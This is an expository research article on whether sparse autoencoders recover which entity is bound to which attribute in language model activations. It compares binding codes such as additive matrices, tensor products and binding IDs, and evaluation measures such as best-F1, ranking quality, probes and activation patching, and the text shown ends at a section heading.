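# Do sparse autoencoders recover which entity is bound to which attribute?

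## Bindings, sparse autoencoders and how recovery is measured

A binding is the information that a particular entity goes with a particular attribute, beyond the fact that both are present. A language model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." needs the bindings, not just the names and cities, to answer where Alice lives. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small auxiliary networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is unclear whether those parts include bindings, partly because this is hard to test experimentally and partly because it is hard to decide what would count as finding one.

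### Two worlds from one set

The unordered set {Alice, Bob, Paris, London} is consistent with Alice living in Paris and Bob in London, but also with Alice living in London and Bob in Paris. Adding "lives in" to the set does not help, because the relation is the same in both cases. If each person lives in a different city, the number of possible pairings grows from two with two people and two cities to 120 with five of each. The Alice and Bob example appears in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a study of a small transformer trained on synthetic facts. *Order by Scale* uses a similar example in which Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand.

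The same ambiguity arises in vectors. Language models compute with vectors, and the simplest way to represent several concepts at once is to add their vectors up. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a plain sum gives the same representation to a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. For Alice and Bob:

$$v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Paris}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{London}} = v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{London}} + v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{Paris}}$$

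Such a sum is the same for both worlds, so nothing computed from it can tell them apart. Real networks must therefore encode more than the sum. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a network that reverses digit sequences. It has to turn (2, 1, 7) into (7, 1, 2) and (2, 7, 1) into (1, 7, 2), so the vector between input and output has to encode the order of the digits as well as which digits are present.

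Alice's home is also a different kind of fact from the location of the Eiffel Tower. A model learns the tower's location in training and stores it in its weights, but Alice's city exists only in the context, and the next prompt may put her in Rome. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies facts given in context, which a model needs to track the entities in a discourse and the relations between them. *AlignSAE* (2025) studies stored knowledge, using GPT-2's activations at the last token of a question, just before the model answers. An SAE's input is only activations, so it can't detect a fact stored in the weights until the model retrieves it. Success with one kind of fact is weak evidence that an SAE can recover the other.

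### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention sub-layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the stream as the main thoroughfare for information in the model. By the full stop after "Alice lives in Paris", attention may have gathered the whole sentence into one vector, which is why Zhang and McCoy read three language models at the full stop.

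Most work with SAEs assumes that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in this space. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas, an activation is a weighted sum of unit vectors, and an inner product approximately recovers each weight:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \approx \langle x, v_i \rangle$$

The number of features $m$ can exceed the number of dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. A space with hundreds of dimensions contains only hundreds of mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other. If two directions have an inner product of 0.05, a feature of strength 1 along one adds a spurious 0.05 to the reading of the other. Hundreds of these errors at once may be harmful, so superposition works best when few features are active at a time.

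### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition means that individual coordinates of the residual stream rarely correspond to single concepts. An SAE is an attempt to recover the underlying directions without labels. The idea descends from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the following form:

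$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for each hidden unit, or latent. There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each latent has a direction, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and these columns together form the dictionary. The decoder scales the directions of the remaining latents by their activations and adds them up to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}$, in practice with a small extra term that reactivates latents that have stopped firing.

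Older SAEs have no fixed $k$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) passes the scores through a ReLU, which zeroes the negative ones, and adds an L1 penalty on the activations to the loss. Gao and colleagues object that this penalty shrinks every positive activation toward zero, including those needed for reconstruction.

A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active latents, even though some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 vectors in a batch and $k = 32$, the method keeps the 131,072 largest activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. In one trained SAE, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, the method replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold, so that the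 result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the average, over batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch.

When the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum of them in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Sparsity narrows the choice by favoring sums with few active latents, on the assumption that any one token involves only a few of the many concepts a model can represent. This does not determine what the latents stand for. Representing Alice and Paris separately takes two active latents, while a single latent for Alice-with-Paris takes one, and the loss has no term for people, cities or pairs. The same pressure contributes to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a general one, and to feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to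 fire where a more specific one has taken over its direction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports absorption even in a BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty.

### What each measure can show

The usual starting point is variance explained, or $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the evaluation data. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of early 2024. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

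High variance explained is a poor guide to whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could devote a latent to every point in space and reconstruct perfectly without capturing any structure. The unexplained remainder can also matter, because a model may depend heavily on a component with little variance. To check for this, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen. The result depends on how they express that damage. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance when the baseline was deleting the residual stream, but by their preferred measure, the same substitution degraded GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

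A linear probe is a classifier of the form $Wx + b$ that a researcher trains with labels to predict a known variable, such as the city, directly from the activation, without using the SAE. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present in a linearly readable form, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

A probe can identify bindings with 100% accuracy even in a model that has no separate direction for any person-city pair. Suppose the vector at a full stop is $v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Paris}}$. A probe with one output for each pair can add a score for the person to a score for the city, and the correct pair gets the highest total.

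Best-F1 moves the test to individual latents. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up of a project on a toy transformer, defines it as follows: for each class, find the latent that best identifies it, then average the resulting F1 scores over classes. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that fall on the class) and recall (the share of the class on which the latent fires):

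$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 sentences of the form "X lives in Y", with ten people, ten cities and each pair appearing ten times. Alice appears in 100 of them. One latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 others, which gives a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.72. Another fires on 40 Alice sentences and no others, which gives an F1 of 0.57. If no other latent has a higher F1, best-F1 for Alice is 0.72.

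Zhang and McCoy use a score based on ranking. Let $P$ be the examples that contain a concept, $N$ those that do not, and $a_i$ the latent's activation on example $i$:

$$\text{Quality} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{a_i > a_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}\{a_i = a_j\}\Big]$$

This is the probability that the latent is more active on a random example with the concept than on one without it, with ties counting half. A latent that never fires scores 0.5. The two measures can give very different scores. The table shows both for two flawless latents on the set of 1,000 sentences, assuming each latent always fires with the same activation.

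| Latent | Target class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires for Alice | Alice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| fires for Alice | Alice with Paris | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| fires for Alice with Paris | Alice | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| fires for Alice with Paris | Alice with Paris | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Alice latent has no information about cities but scores 0.95 on the pair, because most of the 990 negative examples do not involve Alice and are easy to rank. A high quality score on a rare combination is therefore weak evidence of binding. A low best-F1 on pairs may mean that the SAE lost the pairing, or that it has one perfect latent for Alice and another for Paris, each of which scores 0.18 on the pair.

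Best-F1 also averages over classes, so a class that no latent detects lowers the score, whereas Zhang and McCoy average over latents. For an SAE trained without labels, they assign each latent the concept it ranks best on the training data and then score it on fresh data, so a concept assigned to no latent is left out of the average. Their score uses activation strength, whereas best-F1 as computed above uses only whether a latent is on. This matters if a latent is graded, meaning that its value carries information, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports such latents in a toy model. Gao and colleagues' variant also uses the value, since it fits a separate logistic classifier to each latent and counts the best one.

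Every measure so far except the substitution test is correlational. Activation patching is an intervention in which the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Zhang and McCoy use the source prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and a destination prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist". If copying the activation at one layer and token makes the model answer "linguist", that activation controls the answer. They found that the token where patching changes the answer moves from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones.

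This pair of prompts does not isolate a binding, though, because "linguist" is absent from the destination prompt and the patch may only be importing that word. A better source for the Alice and Bob prompt is "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris.", which has the same words in a different pairing. Even then, a successful patch shows where the binding is but not how the vector encodes it.

### Three criteria for capturing a binding

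"The SAE captures the binding" can mean at least three things, and an SAE may satisfy one of them while failing the others.

The conjunctive criterion is the most demanding for the dictionary. It requires one latent per binding, such as a latent that fires for Alice with Paris and for nothing else. Best-F1 on pairs tests this directly. Such latents are easy to interpret, but the number needed grows quickly. Ten people and ten cities need 100 conjunctive latents, where 20 single-element latents would be enough, and a thousand of each need a million. Zhang and McCoy think natural language would require far too many atomic concepts if every combination of word and syntactic slot had its own.

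Under the joint-reading criterion, the SAE needs only factor latents, one for each element, as long as reading them together at one token identifies the binding. If "Alice" and "Paris" are the only person and city latents active at the first full stop, the reader can infer that Alice lives in Paris. This works when each token's vector holds one fact. If the second full stop carries both sentences and all four latents fire there, the reader has only an unordered set and can't tell who lives where. Joint reading also fails when the link lies between tokens, for instance in a binding ID, a matching vector that marks Alice's token and Paris's token as belonging together. A standard SAE processes each activation without regard to its context, a limitation that *Priors in Time* discusses, so it can't compare the two tokens to find the match.

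To count as recovered, a binding has to be readable from a few identifiable latents. A linear probe over all the latents is too easy a test, because the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a linear function of the latents $z$, so anything a linear probe can read from $\hat{x}$ can also be read linearly from $z$.

The editing criterion tests whether latents control the binding. An experimenter turns down the "Paris" latent at Alice's full stop, turns up "London", and asks the model where Alice lives. The edit succeeds if the answer becomes London and Bob's city stays the same. Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction for features in general, testing separately for specificity (the concept is present when the feature fires) and for influence on behaviour. Good detection does not guarantee control, since Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting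 a model's behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. The edit must also be selective, because swapping every active latent at once in effect patches the whole reconstruction and shows little about whether any particular latent carries the binding.

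## What theory predicts for each way of encoding a binding

Whether an SAE can meet any of the three criteria depends first on how the model encodes its bindings. Wattenberg and Viégas survey binding mechanisms proposed over several decades and ask what a dictionary trained on each would contain. They predict two problems, echo features (several latents for one concept) and dark matter (information that the model has but the SAE does not expose). They ran no experiments and call their arguments conjectural. The algebra of each code is exact, but what an SAE learns also depends on the data, the dictionary size and the sparsity limit.

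### Sums and slots

The simplest code is a sum of concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and an SAE should learn one latent per concept from it. As the Alice and Bob example showed, such a sum does not contain information about which entity has which attribute, so no SAE could recover the bindings from it.

Additive matrix binding keeps the sum but transforms each part first:

$$r = Ax + By$$

$A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices for the first and second place, so swapping $x$ and $y$ changes the result. If both matrices are random and orthogonal, they rotate the concept vectors into $2m$ nearly perpendicular directions, $Av_1, \dots, Av_m, Bv_1, \dots, Bv_m$. The inner product $\langle r, Av_i \rangle$ then shows whether concept $i$ is in first place, and $\langle r, Bv_i \rangle$ shows whether it is in second place. Interference increases because twice as many directions share the space.

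A single vector can now hold both facts about Alice and Bob:

$$r = A(v_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{Paris}}) + B(v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{London}})$$

If the two people exchange cities, $A$ applies to London and $B$ to Paris, which gives a different vector.

Transformers have the components for such a code. Each attention head multiplies what it reads from other tokens by its own matrix and adds the product to the residual stream, much like writing to its own slot. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact. Real layers include nonlinearities, and a single head's matrix has low rank, so it erases many of the concept vectors it receives. Different heads' matrices also may not be nearly orthogonal or far from the identity.

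Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues checked part of this in the smallest GPT-2 model (*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, 2024). They computed $M^\top M$ for the word embeddings, the attention matrices and the output matrices of the perceptrons, and found it close to diagonal, which means that each matrix consists of nearly perpendicular vectors. This is encouraging, but additive binding also needs $Av_i$ to be nearly perpendicular to $Bv_j$, which depends on $A^\top B$ and can't be checked one matrix at a time.

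### Echo features

The prediction about echo features follows from a small model of the data. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent sums of concept vectors in which each of the $m$ concepts appears with probability $1/m$, and let the activation be

$$z = x + Ay$$

If $A$ is random, $z$ is a sparse sum of $2m$ nearly perpendicular vectors, with two of them active on average. SAEs are designed for this kind of data, so Wattenberg and Viégas expect a capable SAE to find all $2m$ directions. Each concept then has two latents, one for $v_i$ and one for $Av_i$, but the dictionary doesn't show that the two are related.

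Larger structures give each concept more echoes. In a list of three, each concept has three. A binary tree can use one matrix for left children and another for right children, with $r_p = M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$ at every parent. Since $M_1 M_2 \neq M_2 M_1$ in general, each path from the root has its own product of matrices, so a tree with five levels of branching could give a word 32 echoes.

Wattenberg and Viégas class echo features as a kind of false positive, because the dictionary seems to contain more concepts than the model has. For bindings, though, the duplication is useful. In the two-fact vector above, the active latents would be "Alice in the first fact", "Paris in the first fact", "Bob in the second fact" and "London in the second fact". Together they identify who lives where, if the reader knows which latents belong to the same slot. A researcher who merges the two Paris latents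 as duplicates loses the binding.

Echoes also lower best-F1 if the target classes ignore position. Suppose Paris appears equally often in each of $s$ slots and never in two at once. A latent that perfectly detects Paris in one slot has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/s$ on the class "Paris", so its F1 is $2/(s+1)$, or 0.67 for two slots and 0.22 for eight. Redefining the class as "Paris in the first slot" raises the F1 of the first-slot latent to 1 without any change to the SAE.

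It should be possible to find echoes in a real dictionary, because the same matrix relates every pair. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that matches many redundant latents to each other. Many pairs are needed because, in $n$ dimensions, some matrix maps any $n$ linearly independent vectors exactly onto any $n$ others. A fit on $n$ or fewer such pairs is therefore no evidence of a shared transformation. A convincing test would check whether the matrix also maps latents left out of the fit to their partners.

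### Why the best predictor may be a poor control

Echo features are one possible reason why the best direction for predicting a behaviour may not be the best one for steering it, a gap that Wattenberg and Viégas call the predict/control discrepancy. Their hypothetical example is a layer that does nothing except copy information from the previous token:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If the earlier layer has a direction $v_{\text{tox}}$ for toxic content, the new layer has two: $v_{\text{tox}}$, which marks the current word as toxic, and $Av_{\text{tox}}$, which marks the previous word as toxic. A probe trained on many tokens might learn the sum $v_{\text{tox}} + Av_{\text{tox}}$. But if a probe is trained only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is usually a harmless function word, the probe learns $Av_{\text{tox}}$ alone, because the only sign of toxicity there is the copy from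 the previous word.

Suppose a researcher tries to make the model less toxic by subtracting $Av_{\text{tox}}$ from every token. The next word's toxicity may depend mostly on the current word, say with a weight of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the previous word. The edit then removes only a tenth of the effect, even though the probe that suggested it was accurate. The best edit subtracts $c_1 v_{\text{tox}} + c_2 Av_{\text{tox}}$ with unequal coefficients, and finding those coefficients requires experiments on the model's output.

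The same thing could make an attempt to move Alice to London fail. Turning down one Paris latent may leave an echo that the model relies on more, so a failed edit does not show that the SAE missed the binding. But the example only shows that this explanation is plausible. Probes also pick up features that merely correlate with a behaviour, which would produce the same discrepancy even in a model with no echoes.

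### Products of vectors

A second family of codes multiplies vectors. The basic form is the outer product:

$$r = xy^\top, \qquad ry = x\,(y^\top y) = \lVert y \rVert^2 x$$

The first equation stores the pair as a matrix, and the second recovers $x$ from it, up to scale, given $y$. Order matters because $xy^\top$ and $yx^\top$ generally differ. But the outer product of two 768-entry vectors has 589,824 entries, too many to fit in a 768-dimensional residual stream.

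Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods for representing structures as vectors, and many of them avoid this problem. One method uses circular convolution to compress the outer product to $n$ entries, but compressed bindings can need longer input vectors. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compares binding operations for digit sequences. The full product worked with 20-dimensional vectors, while circular convolution and entry-by-entry multiplication did not. At 60 dimensions, entry-by-entry multiplication did about as well as the full product, and circular convolution worked with one of two workable ways of numbering the positions. Both operations still produce only 60 numbers at that size, compared with 400 for the full product of two 20-dimensional vectors.

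For an SAE the important change is in the number of directions. Let $\pi$ be the projection, and let $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$. Then

$$r = \pi(xy^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

The code has up to $m^2$ directions, one for each ordered pair of concepts. When one concept is active on each side, exactly one of these directions is active, so the natural dictionary consists of conjunctive latents. Common pairs would satisfy the conjunctive criterion perfectly.

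The problem is that a pair may be too rare for an SAE to learn even when both of its concepts are common enough. If 1,000 concepts each appear on either side of a pair once in 1,000 tokens, independently, then a given pair occurs once in a million tokens. Ten million training tokens would contain 10,000 examples of each concept on a given side but only about ten of each pair. Wattenberg and Viégas give "inspiring architecture" as a possible example of such a pair.

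A general latent for "inspiring, whatever it applies to" would not make up for missing pair latents, at least in the idealised case. Averaging the pair directions over all partners gives $\pi(v_i \bar v^\top)$, where $\bar v$ is the mean concept vector. For 1,000 nearly perpendicular unit vectors, that mean has a length of about 0.03. The pairs that share "inspiring" therefore have almost no common direction, and the dictionary captures little of any pair without its own latent.

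A binary version of the idea hides its parts even more thoroughly. It represents two vectors of zeros and ones, $x$ and $y$, as $r = x \oplus P(y)$, where $P$ shuffles the entries of $y$ and $\oplus$ adds without carrying, so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Computing $r \oplus P(y)$ gives back $x$. If $y$ is random, each entry of $r$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $x$ is, so $r$ contains no direction for $x$ that a sparse autoencoder could find.

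It is uncertain how much of this applies to trained networks. Wattenberg and Viégas note that tensor-based methods have no obvious counterpart in deep learning architectures, and that a search for them in the image and text model CLIP had largely negative results. They do see something like the predicted proliferation in a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It has one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Feature splitting would produce the same pattern in a model without tensor-based binding, so the example is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

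### Fillers and roles

Product codes have a long history as an answer to a philosophical objection. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are intrinsically limited in representing structured relations. Smolensky's tensor product representations, published in full in 1990, were one of the replies. They describe a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers "cats", "chase" and "dogs" occupy the roles subject, verb and object. Each filler and role has a vector, and the representation is a sum of outer products:

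$$T = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k = \sum_k f_k r_k^\top$$

Here $f_k$ is the vector of whatever occupies role $k$. Multiplying $T$ by an unbinding vector $u_k$ recovers $f_k$ exactly if $r_k^\top u_k = 1$ and $r_j^\top u_k = 0$ for every other role $j$. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which limits the number of roles to the dimension of the role vectors.

If the roles are one-hot vectors, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each filler has its own column of $T$. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) explains that with dense role vectors, every entry of $T$ mixes contributions from several fillers. This makes individual coordinates unreadable, but an SAE learns directions, which don't have to line up with coordinates.

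Neural networks do not have to store $T$ in this form. Recent work therefore allows an arbitrary linear map $W$ and an offset $b$ on top, giving the activation $h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(T) + b$, where $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the columns of the matrix into one long vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that one can apply $W$ to each product separately before adding. For a fixed set of roles, this turns the formula into a familiar one:

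$$W\,\mathrm{vec}(f r_k^\top) = \underbrace{W(r_k \otimes I)}_{B_k} f \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad h = \sum_k B_k f_k + b$$

The role vector is constant, so it merges with $W$ into a single matrix $B_k$. With two roles, $h = B_1 f_1 + B_2 f_2 + b$, which is additive matrix binding plus a constant. So theory again predicts that an SAE will learn one latent for each filler in each role, with direction $B_k f$. Zhang and McCoy build SAEs this way, with one latent per filler–role pair.

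The reduction also helps to explain why unbinding can work after heavy compression. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, $T$ has 4,096 entries and the network's activation has only 256, so $W$ has no inverse on the full space. Unbinding still worked well with an approximate inverse, and they suggest this may be because the representations do not fill that space. The counts support this explanation, since twenty tokens in six positions produce only 120 filler–role directions, plus a few for special tokens, which fit in 256 dimensions.

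Everything above assumes a small, fixed set of roles. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) instead describes contextual roles, in which a symbol's role is defined by the symbols immediately before and after it. Each role's vector is itself a tensor product, built from the role's parts. Ignoring the ends of the string, an alphabet of three symbols has nine contextual roles and 27 filler–role pairs, while a vocabulary of 1,000 has a million roles and a billion pairs. The matrices $B_k$ are still defined in theory, but no SAE could learn a latent for every pair.

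A dictionary with one latent for each filler-role pair also doesn't show whether the model composes the filler with the role. The model could have memorised an unrelated vector for each pair, or it could apply the same $B_k$ to every filler, and the dictionary would have the same number of directions either way. McCoy and colleagues distinguish these cases by fitting a tensor product to a model's activations with some pairs withheld, then testing the fit on inputs that contain those pairs. If the model had memorised the pairs, the fit could do no better than assign the $n$ leftover fillers to the $n$ empty roles at random, which succeeds with probability $1/n!$. The fit did substantially better than chance on activations at the full stop in seven language models. So the vectors for different pairs follow a common rule, although the models might also have memorised some vectors.

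### When 110 directions become 1,000

Consider a model that stores facts about 100 entities and 10 relations, such as "lives in" and "works in". To look up an attribute it needs an address, the part of a stored fact that identifies the entity and the relation. It could build the address by adding or by multiplying:

$$a_{\text{add}} = \mu + u_e + v_r, \qquad a_{\text{prod}} = W\,\mathrm{vec}(u_e v_r^\top)$$

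where $\mu$ is a constant, $u_e$ is the vector for entity $e$ and $v_r$ the vector for relation $r$. The additive code has 110 directions, 100 for entities and 10 for relations, and each address uses two. The product code has 1,000, and each address uses one. If all pairs are equally common, an entity direction in the additive code is active in one address out of 100, while a direction in the product code is active in one out of 1,000.

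The additive and product codes are both tensor products after a linear map. In the additive code, the roles are "entity of the address", with 100 possible fillers, and "relation of the address", with 10. In the product code, each of the 10 relations is a role, which any of the 100 entities can fill. "One latent per filler and role" therefore means 110 latents for the additive code and 1,000 for the product code. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of a linearly transformed tensor product, so a good tensor-product fit does not show which of them a model uses.

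An additive code also doesn't guarantee that the SAE will learn the 110 factor latents. A dictionary of 1,000 conjunctive latents, each with the direction $u_e + v_r$, reconstructs the same addresses with one active latent instead of two. Its L1 penalty is also lower. If the component vectors are perpendicular unit vectors and the dictionary's directions also have length 1, two factor latents have a total activation of 2, while one conjunctive latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The prediction of 110 latents is reliable only if the dictionary is too small to hold the pairs, or if many pairs are too rare to justify their own latents.

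This qualification also applies to the prediction of $2m$ echo features, since a wide SAE could learn combinations of $v_i$ and $Av_j$ instead. The worked example is close to a real case, a trained toy model in which *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports an approximately additive address. *Investigating Relational Composition* counts 1,000 entity–relation pairs in that model.

### What a linear readout can prove

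Adding a score for each part, as in the Alice and Paris example, lets a linear probe identify all 1,000 pairs in the additive code. Suppose the 110 component vectors are linearly independent. Then for each entity $e'$ there is a vector $\tilde u_{e'}$ whose inner product is 1 with $u_{e'}$ and 0 with the other 109 components, and likewise a vector $\tilde v_{r'}$ for each relation. Give the probe one output per pair, with weights $\tilde u_{e'} + \tilde v_{r'}$:

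$$s_{e',r'} = \langle a_{\text{add}} - \mu,\ \tilde u_{e'} + \tilde v_{r'} \rangle = \mathbb{1}\{e = e'\} + \mathbb{1}\{r = r'\}$$

The correct pair scores 2. The 9 pairs with only the right entity and the 99 with only the right relation score 1, and the other 891 score 0, so choosing the highest score always gives the correct pair. The probe computes all 1,000 outputs from the same 110 readings.

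A conjunctive latent also doesn't prove that the model itself represents the conjunction, because the SAE's encoder can create one from a sum. The encoder can compute $s_{e',r'} - 1.5$ and set negative values to zero, which gives a latent that fires for Alice with "lives in" and for nothing else. Knittel and colleagues describe the same mechanism for neurons in a transformer's perceptron layers, where a sufficiently negative bias turns a sum into a logical AND. A model that only adds an entity to a relation can therefore still yield a perfect best-F1 on pairs.

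The opposite error is also possible. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) considers a code, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, that gives each combination of color and shape its own neuron. A linear probe can detect "red" perfectly by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

The same example suggests a better test. With one neuron per combination, a linear function can pick out black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. An additive code makes this impossible. Any linear function $g$ of an additive address, with or without a constant term, satisfies

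$$g(\text{Alice, lives}) + g(\text{Bob, works}) = g(\text{Alice, works}) + g(\text{Bob, lives})$$

so the two pairs on the left can't both lie above a threshold while the two on the right lie below it. A probe that makes this separation has found something beyond the sum. How large that something is still matters, because real activations are never perfectly additive and a probe may exploit a deviation too small for the model to use.

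Perfect accuracy on pairs is stronger evidence of binding when one vector holds several facts. If a vector is the plain sum of the addresses Alice–"lives in" and Bob–"works in", then Alice–"works in" and Bob–"lives in" also score 2, the same as the true pairs. A probe on such a vector can't tell the four pairs apart, so if a probe on the model's vectors reliably finds the two true pairs, the model encodes more than which entities and relations are present.

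A model can pack 1,000 separate pair directions into far fewer than 1,000 dimensions. Olah's distinction between composition and superposition explains why. Composition represents an object by several features that can combine freely, such as a color and a shape, and it competes with superposition for the same capacity. For example, four binary neurons can distinguish 16 colored shapes if each colored shape has its own pattern, but a linear readout then can't pick out most colors or shapes. Pair directions combine very little, since only one is active per address, so they leave more capacity for superposition.

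### Links between tokens

In the codes so far, one vector contains the whole binding. A transformer can also spread it over two tokens. One way, familiar from programming, is a pointer. The vector at token $i$ includes the position of token $j$ instead of its content:

$$r = t_i + A_r\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ encodes position $j$ and $A_r$ marks the relation. A later attention head can recover $p_j$ and read whatever is there. By the reasoning that predicts echo features, an SAE could learn a latent for each relation and position, for example "city at token 5". That latent would fire whether token 5 was Paris or London. Someone with the prompt in hand could look up the city, but the latent alone would not give it.

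A model may also encode a relation in how one token's vector relates to another's. In a linear relational embedding, $t_i \approx At_j + b$ holds when the two tokens stand in a particular relation, which determines $A$ and $b$. An SAE that processes $t_i$ and $t_j$ separately may find good latents for both entities but none for the relation between them.

Binding IDs are the hardest case. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the mechanism, for which Feng and Steinhardt had reported evidence in pretrained models, with a low-rank matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that extracts a marker from each token. Two tokens belong together if

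$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_j$$

The markers only have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. They don't have to mean anything or recur across prompts, and in the extreme case they are effectively random. An SAE learns a direction when using it reduces the loss on many training examples, and random markers have no such direction. The SAE might leave the markers in the reconstruction error, or it might use latents for the axes of the marker subspace. The second option would preserve the markers in the reconstruction but spread each one over latents that have no meaning of their own. In both cases the markers would be dark matter, meaning information that the SAE's interpretable latents don't capture.

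Whether this happens depends on the markers that models use. If a model gives the first pair in every prompt roughly the same marker, and the second pair a different one, an SAE could learn latents for "first pair" and "second pair". A reader could then match Alice to Paris by comparing the latents at their two tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas claim only that the markers need not cluster.

They also propose training SAEs on differences between token vectors, because some syntactic relations seem to appear in those differences. With binding IDs, the markers of two matching tokens cancel, so a bound pair has a difference close to zero in the marker subspace. Latents activate when a feature is present, so they are poorly suited to detecting this absence.

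### Order in relative magnitudes

A model can also store order in how strongly each concept appears:

$$r = \alpha x + \beta y, \qquad \alpha \neq \beta$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, "Alice, then Bob" becomes $0.7\,v_{\text{Alice}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{Bob}}$, and the reverse order swaps the coefficients. Comparing the vector's inner products with $v_{\text{Alice}}$ and $v_{\text{Bob}}$ recovers the order. The same code could mark two facts by giving Alice and Paris a strength of 0.7 and Bob and London a strength of 0.3. However, anything else that changes a concept's strength can corrupt the order. The code also can't keep the two strengths separate when both places hold the same concept, because Alice followed by Alice adds up to $v_{\text{Alice}}$ at full strength.

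Formally, this is additive matrix binding with $A = \alpha I$ and $B = \beta I$. These matrices scale vectors without rotating them, so $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ point the same way and the argument for echo features fails. *Order by Scale* reports this kind of code in a small attention-only transformer, where theory had suggested separate directions.

An SAE should then learn $m$ graded latents, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes latents whose values track the order. Measures that only record whether a latent fires would miss the order, because the same two latents fire for both orders. A strict sparsity limit could drop the weaker concept. Even when nothing is lost, the dictionary has the same directions as one trained on plain sums, so a list of its latents doesn't show that the model stores order.

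## Experiments on feature splitting, absorption and composed features

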